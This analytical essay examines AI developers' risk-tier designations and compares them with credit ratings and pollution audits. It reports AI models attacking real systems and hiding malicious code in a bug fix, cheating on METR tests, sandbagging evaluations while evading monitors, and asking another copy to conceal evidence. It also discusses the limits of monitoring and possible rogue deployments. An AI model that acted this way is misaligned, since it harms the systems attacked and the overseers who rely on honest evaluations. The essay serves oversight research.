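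The 25 days between the August warning and the September designation are also awkward for OpenAI. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated a failure to rule out High as enough to apply that tier. With Astra, it made the same kind of finding about Critical and took many of the steps that a Critical model needs, but waited for more evidence before formally designating the model Critical. The delay matters because a Critical model must have safeguards during development, and on August 7 OpenAI was still putting some of them in place. The pause on non-compliant work may have closed that gap in practice, but an outsider would need a list of the work that continued and the protections covering it to know.

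### The risk levels in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic escalated in a different way in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026. The levels in that report describe how much risk remains after the company's safeguards, so they aren't tiers in the strict sense. A model can be over a capability threshold while the remaining risk is low. The report covers four threats:

| Threat | Change since February | Main reason |
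|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Raised from "very low" to "low" | Models had attacked real computer systems during tests |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | February's "very low" corrected to "low" | Filters had been off for contractors |
| Automated research | "Low", with less confidence (accounts of the February level differ) | The best tests had saturated |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Still "low" | Substantial uncertainty |

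These entries draw mainly on a security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reports two increases and says the risk from automated research stayed at "low". But METR, which reviewed that part of the February report, described the risk level claimed there as "very low". If METR's description is right, there were three increases. Either way, no threat rose above "low".

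The misalignment rating went up mostly because of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve the change.

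Anthropic quickly took these tests into account, although they came after the report's July 15 cutoff. It raised the rating less than three weeks after they ended and before it had reviewed the transcripts. It presented the increase as a precaution, writing that its arguments probably still supported "very low". But the increase may have been necessary. As thezvi noticed, Anthropic rated one component of the misalignment risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low" in the same chapter. If the word means the same thing in both places, the total risk can't be lower than that component, so the overall rating could not have been "very low".

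The speed of the response also depended on somebody else finding the problem, so even a prompt reaction to the news could still come late. Anthropic's own review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could affirm that there were no others. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

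The correction on known weapons concerned the safeguards that Anthropic had switched on in May 2025. The Next Web reported that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic from then until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by their employers, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. Even so, when it assigned a favourable rating in February, it had wrongly assumed that the safeguard was working for these users.

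### An honest increase on a compressed scale

Anthropic's earlier ratings of misalignment risk suggest that its scale is compressed at the bottom. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in its pilot report of October 2025, and "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) again used "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models. The level stayed the same across all three ratings, and only the qualifying phrases showed any change.

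An unchanged risk level can be correct if safeguards improve as fast as the models become more dangerous. A company that won't use or release a model until its risk is low will also publish mostly low ratings.

A bigger problem is that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition, as thezvi complains. If "low" meant a yearly chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 2%, an increase from 0.09% to 0.11% would change the level, but a roughly 17-fold increase, from 0.11% to 1.9%, would not. Without published boundaries, readers can't tell which kind of increase took place in August, and a company's risk estimate can rise a great deal without reaching "medium". Thezvi would be inclined to use "medium" already, which shows how much two people can disagree about the level after reading the same document.

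The August report therefore looks like honest escalation on a scale too coarse to show how far the risk rose. Anthropic raised the risk rating on evidence it could have left for the next report, and it disclosed an embarrassing failure. But "low" still covers a wide range of risk, and moving from "very low" to "low" seems to have required little of the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly. Anthropic did plan to keep Model 2 for internal use, but told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

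### Do the escalations refute inflation?

These cases show that a company will sometimes give its own product a bad rating, which refutes the crudest version of the charge of grade inflation. OpenAI delayed its flagship model and Anthropic accepted filters that annoyed its customers, although each could have defended a more favourable tier. The publicity value of a dangerous-sounding product seems too small to explain all of these decisions. Thezvi, who rejects many of the arguments in Anthropic's report, still thinks that both companies have so far made good decisions about what to release.

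The number of models a developer has moved to a higher-risk tier is weak evidence against grade inflation, because it leaves out the models that should have moved and didn't. Credit rating agencies also downgrade. All three major agencies eventually cut Enron to junk, but critics said they did it too late.

An outside body has looked for such a delay in one case. In its August report, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. If the July models had crossed it, the declaration came almost four months late.

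A different theory fits the four cases in the table just as well. Under this theory, developers move a model to a higher-risk tier once its safeguards are ready, because by then the change has few drawbacks for them. They can then be honest about what the model can do with little risk to themselves, as long as they also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The dates look suspicious, since the first three designations coincided with releases and Astra's came two days before one.

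Those coincidences are weaker evidence than they seem. The frameworks forbid a release until the safeguards are in place, and companies usually announce a tier in the document published with the product. An honest developer that follows its own rules will therefore announce the tier, the safeguards and the release at about the same time.

Two events count against the strong form of the theory. OpenAI could have kept quiet about Astra in August, when its protections weren't finished, but it announced the problem and paused some of its work. Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November, although thezvi's view in August was that the company was not close to completing the protections it planned for that threshold. But Williams and Freund note that these plans are goals with "no hard commitments", so Anthropic could make the declaration without having to stop anything. That fits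 a weaker version of the theory, in which developers move a model to a higher tier when the consequences are manageable, either because the safeguards are ready or because the rules don't strictly require them.

### When the judgement moves to the safeguards

Once a model is in a higher tier, its developer has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it faces the same incentives as before. If another month of work on them costs as much as escalation did in the earlier example and would prevent the same harm, the work is worthwhile for society whenever the chance of that harm is above 5%, but for the developer only when it is above 20%. An honest designation means the safeguards apply, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the two cut-offs.

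Testing whether a model's safeguards are sufficient is also at least as hard as testing what the model can do. Safeguards look strong when testers make only a weak effort to break them, just as a model looks harmless when elicitation is weak.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and other layers, including filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts, should stop many of them. No single refusal rate can establish that the safeguards meet OpenAI's standard.

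OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about monitoring, which it relies on as a second layer of defence in case Astra itself tries to do something unauthorised. The company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. But OpenAI had seen no sign of hidden reasoning, and it found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions when nobody was pushing it to misbehave. It decided that the improvement in behaviour outweighed the loss of visibility. That may well be right, but OpenAI was comparing two trends that have no common unit, and it wanted to release the model.

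A safeguard can also be strong where the developer tests it and absent elsewhere. Anthropic's weapons filters didn't cover its contractors. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the models that carried it out were in a test environment where those safeguards weren't running. A higher tier wouldn't have helped in either case unless someone had also checked where the protections applied.

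Developers make some of their most important decisions outside the tiers. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, and began selling it, under the name Claude Fable 5, only when broader filters were ready. The company's policy has no threshold for hacking, so no designation required the delay. The delay is good evidence that the company can be cautious without a rule, but without one, the public had no published standard for judging when the filters were good enough.

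### Dates that would separate the explanations

Cases where the safeguards took a long time to build would be the most useful. If a developer learns on day 0 that its model is probably over a threshold and follows the evidence, it will make the designation at about the same time whether the safeguards are ready on day 10 or day 200, whereas a developer that waits for the safeguards will make it when they are ready. When the safeguards are ready within a few weeks, as Astra's were, both kinds of developer make the designation at almost the same time.

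For each model, an investigator would need to know when a test first produced a worrying result, when the people who decide the tier saw it, when each required safeguard passed its own tests, and when the company assigned the higher tier. The first date matters most and is the least likely to be public. OpenAI reported that its evidence on Astra came from "the past few days" before August 7, but versions of the model existed before then, and their scores would show whether OpenAI could have known sooner. A developer could also delay the first worrying result by scheduling the hard tests late, so the investigator would want the testing plan too.

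The records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would also help, particularly any draft that recommended Critical before September 1 or any discussion of withholding the designation until the safeguards were finished. So would Anthropic's internal assessments of the research threshold between July and November. An early draft that reached the less favourable conclusion, followed by a long wait with no new evidence, would suggest that the company delayed the decision, while evidence that accumulated steadily until the decision would suggest honest uncertainty.

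To show whether leniency has moved from the tier to the safeguards, a developer could write down, before testing the safeguards, the minimum results it requires for release. These could include a refusal rate, a number of expert hours without a successful jailbreak, or a list of places where monitoring must be running. If the developer then released the model without meeting these requirements, or lowered them after seeing the results, outsiders would have evidence that it had been honest about the tier but not about the safeguards. The developer wouldn't have to publish details that could help an attacker. It could give the requirements to an outside assessor before the tests, and the assessor could report whether they were met.

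## Checking tiers against outside evidence

Internal dates and drafts can show whether a developer delayed a decision. Checking whether the decision was right requires evidence that the developer doesn't control. Credit rating agencies get such evidence every year, because each borrower they rate either pays or defaults.

A rating agency's basic tool for checking its grades is a default table, which shows how many of the companies that held each grade at the start of a year had defaulted by the end. S&P's *2017 Annual European Corporate Default Study* (2018) reports that 1.0% of rated companies in Europe defaulted in 2017, including 2.4% of those with speculative grades. If companies with lower grades default more often, the ratings are in the right order. It is harder to tell whether the ratings are at the right level, because a letter grade doesn't stand for a particular default rate.

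Researchers can get around this by comparing different kinds of borrower. Moody's and S&P have both claimed that a grade means the same thing for every kind of bond. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund tested the claim on Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (2017). The Review of Finance, which published the paper, summarises the results:

| Type of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated |
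|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 | +12 points |
| US cities and states | 0% | 0.44 | −48 points |
| National governments | 0% | 0.36 | −18 points |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2 points |
| Structured securities | 26.97% | 0.16 | +36 points |

The accuracy ratio is zero if the grades are no better than random at picking out the bonds that will default, and it rises as defaults concentrate in the lower grades. It measures only how the grades order the bonds, so it would stay the same if an agency moved every bond up two grades.

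A-rated structured securities defaulted about 50 times as often as A-rated company bonds, so an A didn't mean the same thing for both. The bonds in the row for financial firms defaulted eight times as often as company bonds, yet Moody's upgraded slightly more of them than it downgraded, so an agency's later corrections aren't reliable.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund found that the differences in later upgrades and downgrades remained after they controlled for when the bonds were issued. The differences were largest in 2007–10 but not confined to those years, which is evidence that the 27% does not just reflect bad luck in the one crisis when structured securities failed together. They attribute the differences to fees, because ratings were most generous where the agencies earned most. In 2005 the agencies earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured securities as from rating company bonds.

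Errors in credit ratings matter to anyone who relies on the ratings. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a paper's simulations of a bank that used company default rates to judge the risk of a portfolio of structured bonds with similar ratings. In one range of simulations, losses averaged 99% of the bank's capital.

Defaults can also settle a disagreement between raters. In India, Baghai and Becker found that agencies that sold other services to an issuer rated it 0.3 of a notch higher than agencies that didn't. Within each broad grade, the issuers that bought other services defaulted more often, which points to leniency rather than better knowledge of the issuer.

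Market prices provide a faster check. If investors demand a much higher interest rate on one A-rated bond than on others, they probably think the grade is too generous. But prices also reflect how easily a bond can be resold and how nervous investors are, and some investors judge the risk by the grade itself. A Moody's analyst argued in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2012) that ratings that simply followed prices would be accurate but almost useless for managing a portfolio, because they would change constantly.

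Credit rating agencies also seem to rate a company more accurately when others publish informed opinions about it. Fong, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied companies that stock analysts stopped covering for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. The companies' credit ratings became more optimistic and predicted defaults less well, especially for those close to default.

### What a rival rater did to S&P

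The best evidence on a rival rater concerns Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…* (Xia, 2014) compares S&P's ratings of the same firms before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. The data contained about 12,000 observations of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014).

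To measure risk independently of both agencies, Xia used a standard formula that estimates a firm's chance of default from its share price and debts. S&P's ratings tracked this measure only weakly before Egan-Jones arrived and became three times as responsive to it afterwards. Investors also reacted more strongly than before in the three days around an S&P downgrade, which suggests that the downgrades had become more informative.

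S&P responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. If S&P had just been borrowing a competitor's information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia concludes that S&P was protecting its reputation, since a rater looks worse when a rival is first to spot trouble than when a rival is first to spot an improvement. But part of this evidence could also be coincidence, because a firm in decline might get a low grade from the faster agency and later a downgrade from the slower one even if neither influenced the other. Xia used three methods to separate cause from coincidence, but Egan-Jones still chose which firms to cover and when.

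Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate than Egan-Jones's. S&P may owe some of its accuracy to competition from Egan-Jones, so a rival may help even if it isn't the better rater. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers also voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, and the effect was greater where the agencies paid by issuers tended to inflate ratings.

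### Why AI has no default table

Nobody can build a default table for AI risk tiers because the harms are too rare, safeguards hide what the models can do, and developers replace the models too quickly.

Suppose 100 models are in use for a year and none causes a catastrophe. This would happen 90% of the time if each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, and 37% of the time if each had a 1 in 100 chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance per model is below 1 in 1,000, an observer would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe.

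Safeguards can also make the public record a misleading check on tiers. A tier describes what a model could do without safeguards, but the public record shows what happened with them in place. A model correctly rated High gets strong protections, while an equally capable model wrongly rated below High gets weaker ones. The model rated High could then have fewer recorded incidents, and a table of incidents by tier would make the High tier look safer.

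Credit analysts can pool decades of ratings on one scale, but AI developers revise their scales every few months and replace their models almost as often. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI released the much stronger Astra ten weeks later. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

### A second rater who can't see the first answer

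The closest substitute for a default table is a second opinion from an assessor who doesn't know which tier the developer chose. The assessor receives the text of the threshold, the test results and access to the model, then submits a sealed tier to a third party before the developer announces its own. A disagreement favours the developer if the developer chose the lower-risk tier.

If neither rater leans in either direction, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Six disagreements can then go 64 equally likely ways, and seven of those have at least five in the developer's favour, so a result like that would happen by chance 11% of the time. For at least 10 of 12, it is 79 ways out of 4,096, or 2%. A 10 of 12 split is therefore reason for suspicion, while 5 of 6 is too likely to happen by chance to be persuasive.

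The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The assessor really is blind. One who knows the developer's answer may drift towards it, or away from it to look independent.
- The investigator counts every disagreement, and chose the models before seeing any results.
- The disagreements are independent. If 12 of them come from four closely related groups of models and turn on the same argument each time, they are closer to four observations, and even 4 out of 4 would happen by chance 6% of the time.
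- The assessor has no lean either. A strict assessor facing a fair developer produces the same 10 of 12 as a fair assessor facing a lenient one.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because the test shows that two raters differ but not which one is right. An investigator could ask the same assessor to rate other companies' models, or add a second assessor known for scepticism about AI risk. If both assessors find the developer too generous, the disagreement is less likely to be due to the first assessor's strictness.

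A small record can also fail to reveal a real bias. Suppose three-quarters of disagreements favour the developer in the long run. With 12 disagreements, the investigator would see 10 or more in the developer's favour only 39% of the time. With 24, the investigator would see 17 or more in this developer's favour 77% of the time, and a result like that would happen by chance only 3% of the time. But if the raters agree on four designations out of five, getting 24 disagreements takes 120 designations. OpenAI made nine in September 2026, covering three models in three areas. Two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, got the same rating in every area, so the nine provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Concentrating on models near a threshold would help, since raters rarely disagree about easy cases.

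Two raters can also agree because they share a mistake, so a long run of agreement is reassuring only if they used different tests.

### METR's second opinion on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) came fairly close to giving a second rating when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR had planned to rely on its "time horizon" measure, which is how many hours of skilled human work a software task can take before a model's success rate falls to 50%. But Sol cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

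| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

One decision about scoring changes the result at least 24-fold. METR had a standard rule, which limited its freedom to pick a convenient answer, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's rating than a blind rating would be, because OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores.

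A second assessor should also report how well the evidence supports the tier, because an assessor can agree with the developer's answer but reject the reasoning, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Testing again after release

An assessor can also retest a model months later with better tools and more effort. If the model now crosses a threshold that its developer had ruled out, the developer's conclusion was wrong, but the developer was not necessarily lenient. If the new result depends on a prompting method that existed at the time of the original tests, the testers didn't try hard enough. If someone invented the method later, the developer may have been careful but unlucky, although it should still have left a margin for such inventions.

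Outsiders can rarely check a developer's risk tiers alone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, only three of which METR did without the developer's involvement. All three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen whose weights anyone can download. An outsider who tests the public version of a closed model is partly testing its refusals, and needs the developer to supply a version without them.

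How much refusals lower a model's score depends on the test. OpenAI's card for Astra reports that counting refusals as correct answers raised its score on one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from 48% to 63%, but on another only from 41% to 45%, still short of the 54% threshold. On three of the newer design tests, OpenAI also ran a version trained not to refuse. It did slightly better than the ordinary Astra on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals probably weren't lowering Astra's scores much on those tests.

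A model that deliberately underperforms would mislead the second assessor as easily as the first. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform by choice.

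### Forecasts with dates on them

A developer that concludes a model is below a risk threshold could attach a prediction to that decision, such as a 5% chance that an outside tester will show within six months that the model was above it. Such a prediction could be checked without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose the developer made ten of these predictions and three came true. If the 5% estimates were accurate and the cases were independent, three or more would come true only about 1% of the time. Ten predictions could therefore expose severe overconfidence, but not a slight bias.

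METR has made informal forecasts of this kind. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated research or models copying themselves beyond human control. In November, METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. The forecast held up, but METR had not given a probability, and it assessed the forecast itself.

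Another forecast was far too low. The paper *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict how hard a problem AI models could solve without writing out any reasoning, an ability that makes models harder to monitor. Its median prediction was that models could pass 7 minutes of human work by 2028, and it predicted 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached roughly 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, according to the follow-up post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The UK government's AI Security Institute independently estimated 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

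These forecasters had no model to sell, so their error can't be blamed on commercial pressure. Developers can also underestimate a model because progress is faster than they expect. An investigator would separate that mistake from a self-serving one by comparing the developer's forecasts with those of outsiders who had the same information. If both were too low by the same amount, commercial pressure would be an unlikely cause.

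### Incidents and reference models

Incident records can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a real company's systems, but not that it lacks one. Months without an incident may mean only that nobody tried or nobody noticed.

The number of incidents is even harder to interpret. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them, because more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. But METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A falling count is therefore ambiguous unless investigators also test how often the monitoring catches misbehaviour they have planted.

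Developers could detect shifts in their own standards by re-rating a fixed set of older models whenever a test or threshold changes. If the new rules put a model in a lower tier, the standard has loosened, because the model itself hasn't changed. Exam boards similarly reuse a few old questions to compare one year's paper with the next.

Astra's system card shows why this would help. OpenAI retired its two older tests for High hacking ability because models had saturated them, and replaced two of its three tests of biological design. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on many of the new tests, which gives readers one point of comparison. In one of the retired biology tests, the model had to find the single protein in each group of five that binds to a target. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, although picking at random would give 20%. Scores this low are weak evidence of what a model can do, and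 a wider set of reference models might have exposed the problem earlier.

The set would need models from across the scale, ideally including some with public weights so that outsiders could repeat the work. It couldn't help at the very top of the scale, where no earlier model has the abilities in question.

### What outside testers can see

Outside bodies already test models, but they mostly publish scores and findings without assigning a tier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without refusals, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR still couldn't check whether training was teaching OpenAI's models to behave better or only to evade the monitoring. It wrote that checking this would take deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

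METR got further in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including some not yet public. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This finding covers the industry as a whole, so it can't be used to check any single tier designation, but nobody could have reached it from public documents.

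A lack of time limits outside testers as much as a lack of access does. The AI Security Institute ran four tests of how easily Astra could evade monitoring, and found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning on 93% of attempts, compared with 48% for Sol. But the institute couldn't complete tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

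Sometimes the outside result agrees closely with the developer's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses as one of its tests for High. It ran its own virology test on a pre-release version of Astra, and the model scored 57.8% on the questions it didn't refuse. OpenAI's figures were 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as right. All three scores are far above the 31% threshold, so the way refusals are scored doesn't affect the tier.

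Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to describe how much an outside assessor has to rely on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. An assessor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

### Grades for companies and documents

The best-known outside grades are for companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4.0. They reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to June 3.

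| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only a result of using standards from older industries.

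Neither set of grades shows whether a model is in the right tier. The index combines tests of dangerous abilities with watermarking, user privacy, military contracts and protection for whistleblowers. A company could improve its grade by treating whistleblowers better without changing how it rates its models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for their safety frameworks, although neither has published one. According to the index, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

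Stelling and colleagues come closer to the subject, but they scored whether a commitment appears in the document. They acknowledge that this measures neither the commitment's quality nor whether the company keeps it. Suppose one company promises to escalate whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and another promises only to consider escalating. The first deserves the higher score. But if it interprets a doubtful result generously and the second escalates on the same evidence, the second has the more accurate tier despite its weaker commitment.

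Framework scores are more useful for judging which companies' tiers an outsider could check. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A second assessor would therefore sometimes disagree with these companies about what the wording means rather than about the model.

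## Who appoints and pays the outside assessor

An outside assessment is a useful check on a developer only if the developer can't punish the assessor for an unwelcome answer. The strongest evidence on how to protect assessors comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors and then measured the pollution themselves.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

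Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of what they release into the air and water. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

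Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 plants, which they ran with the state regulator. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the auditor reported.
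- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

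The researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, and the backchecks found 59%. Economists look for this kind of clustering at a threshold as a sign of manipulation, and here a second measurement confirmed it.

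Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that figure by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

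The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay may have had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

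### What would carry over to a handful of AI developers

About 40 audit firms served the plants in the experiment, but only a few organisations can test a frontier AI model well. For some dangers, there may be just one or two.

The central pool is the easiest part of the experiment to copy. A government could charge each large developer a levy and pay the assessors from it. The experiment didn't test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves. But a compulsory levy would keep the pool's important feature, that no plant could withhold its auditor's fee. A voluntary pool would be weaker, because a developer that disliked its assessments could threaten to leave.

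Random assignment can work with very few assessors. If a developer rehires 80% of lenient assessors and 20% of strict ones, being lenient raises an assessor's chance of the next contract by 60 percentage points. If a public body instead picks one of three qualified assessors at random, each has a one-in-three chance whatever it reported last time. Where only one organisation is qualified, random assignment is impossible, but the public body could still appoint it so that the developer can't drop it. Neither arrangement removes other ties, such as an assessor's hope of consulting work or its staff's hope of a job at the developer.

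Backchecks work better for AI tests than for pollution because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas a plant's emissions can change between visits. If an assessor runs 30 tests and distorts the results of three, a second team that repeats six at random has a 50% chance of repeating at least one of those three.

The second team can check a score this way, but no instrument can measure whether the scores amount to "significant uplift". If assessors earned more for agreeing about a model's tier, they would have a reason to guess each other's answers. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore works much better for the test results than for the final judgement.

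Gujarat's plants also had a reason to care about a truthful report, because in the year before the experiment the authorities had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten at least once. An honest assessment of an AI model will change little unless the developer faces comparable consequences for a bad result.

### What reform did for credit ratings

US lawmakers and regulators tried or considered several pieces of this for credit rating agencies, but never the whole package.

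Under a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a bank that hires an agency to rate an asset-backed security must post the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other agencies can use the information to publish their own ratings. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) explains that this makes it harder for a bank to push its chosen agency towards a generous rating, because a rival's lower rating could reveal the inflation. The SEC estimates that the rule costs the whole industry about $14 million a year, which is small for a market with about 1,480 new deals a year.

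The drawback is that an agency that wasn't hired would have to spend its analysts' time on a rating that earns no fee and may annoy a future client. The SEC adopted the rule in 2009, and in 2019 it directed its staff to look further into whether the rule was effective. An AI developer could likewise give a second tester the same model and data as the first, but the tester would need funding to use them.

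Congress also came close to taking the choice of rater away from issuers. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to study a system in which a public body would assign a rating agency to each structured security. According to the law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC had to adopt that system unless it found a better alternative. The staff delivered their study in 2012, and the SEC chose not to write the rule. *Credit Rating Agencies: Background and Regulatory Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that one of the staff's concerns was that an issuer could still shop for an extra rating to set beside the assigned one.

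That objection is weaker for AI. Bond investors can rely on any rating they like, so an extra one has value. If the law tied safeguards only to the tier an assigned assessor chose, another assessor's more favorable report would bring a developer little except publicity. The bond market offers some support for this. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to stop using credit ratings in their rules, and *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies near the investment-grade line then became less likely to seek a third rating.

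### When raters fear being sued

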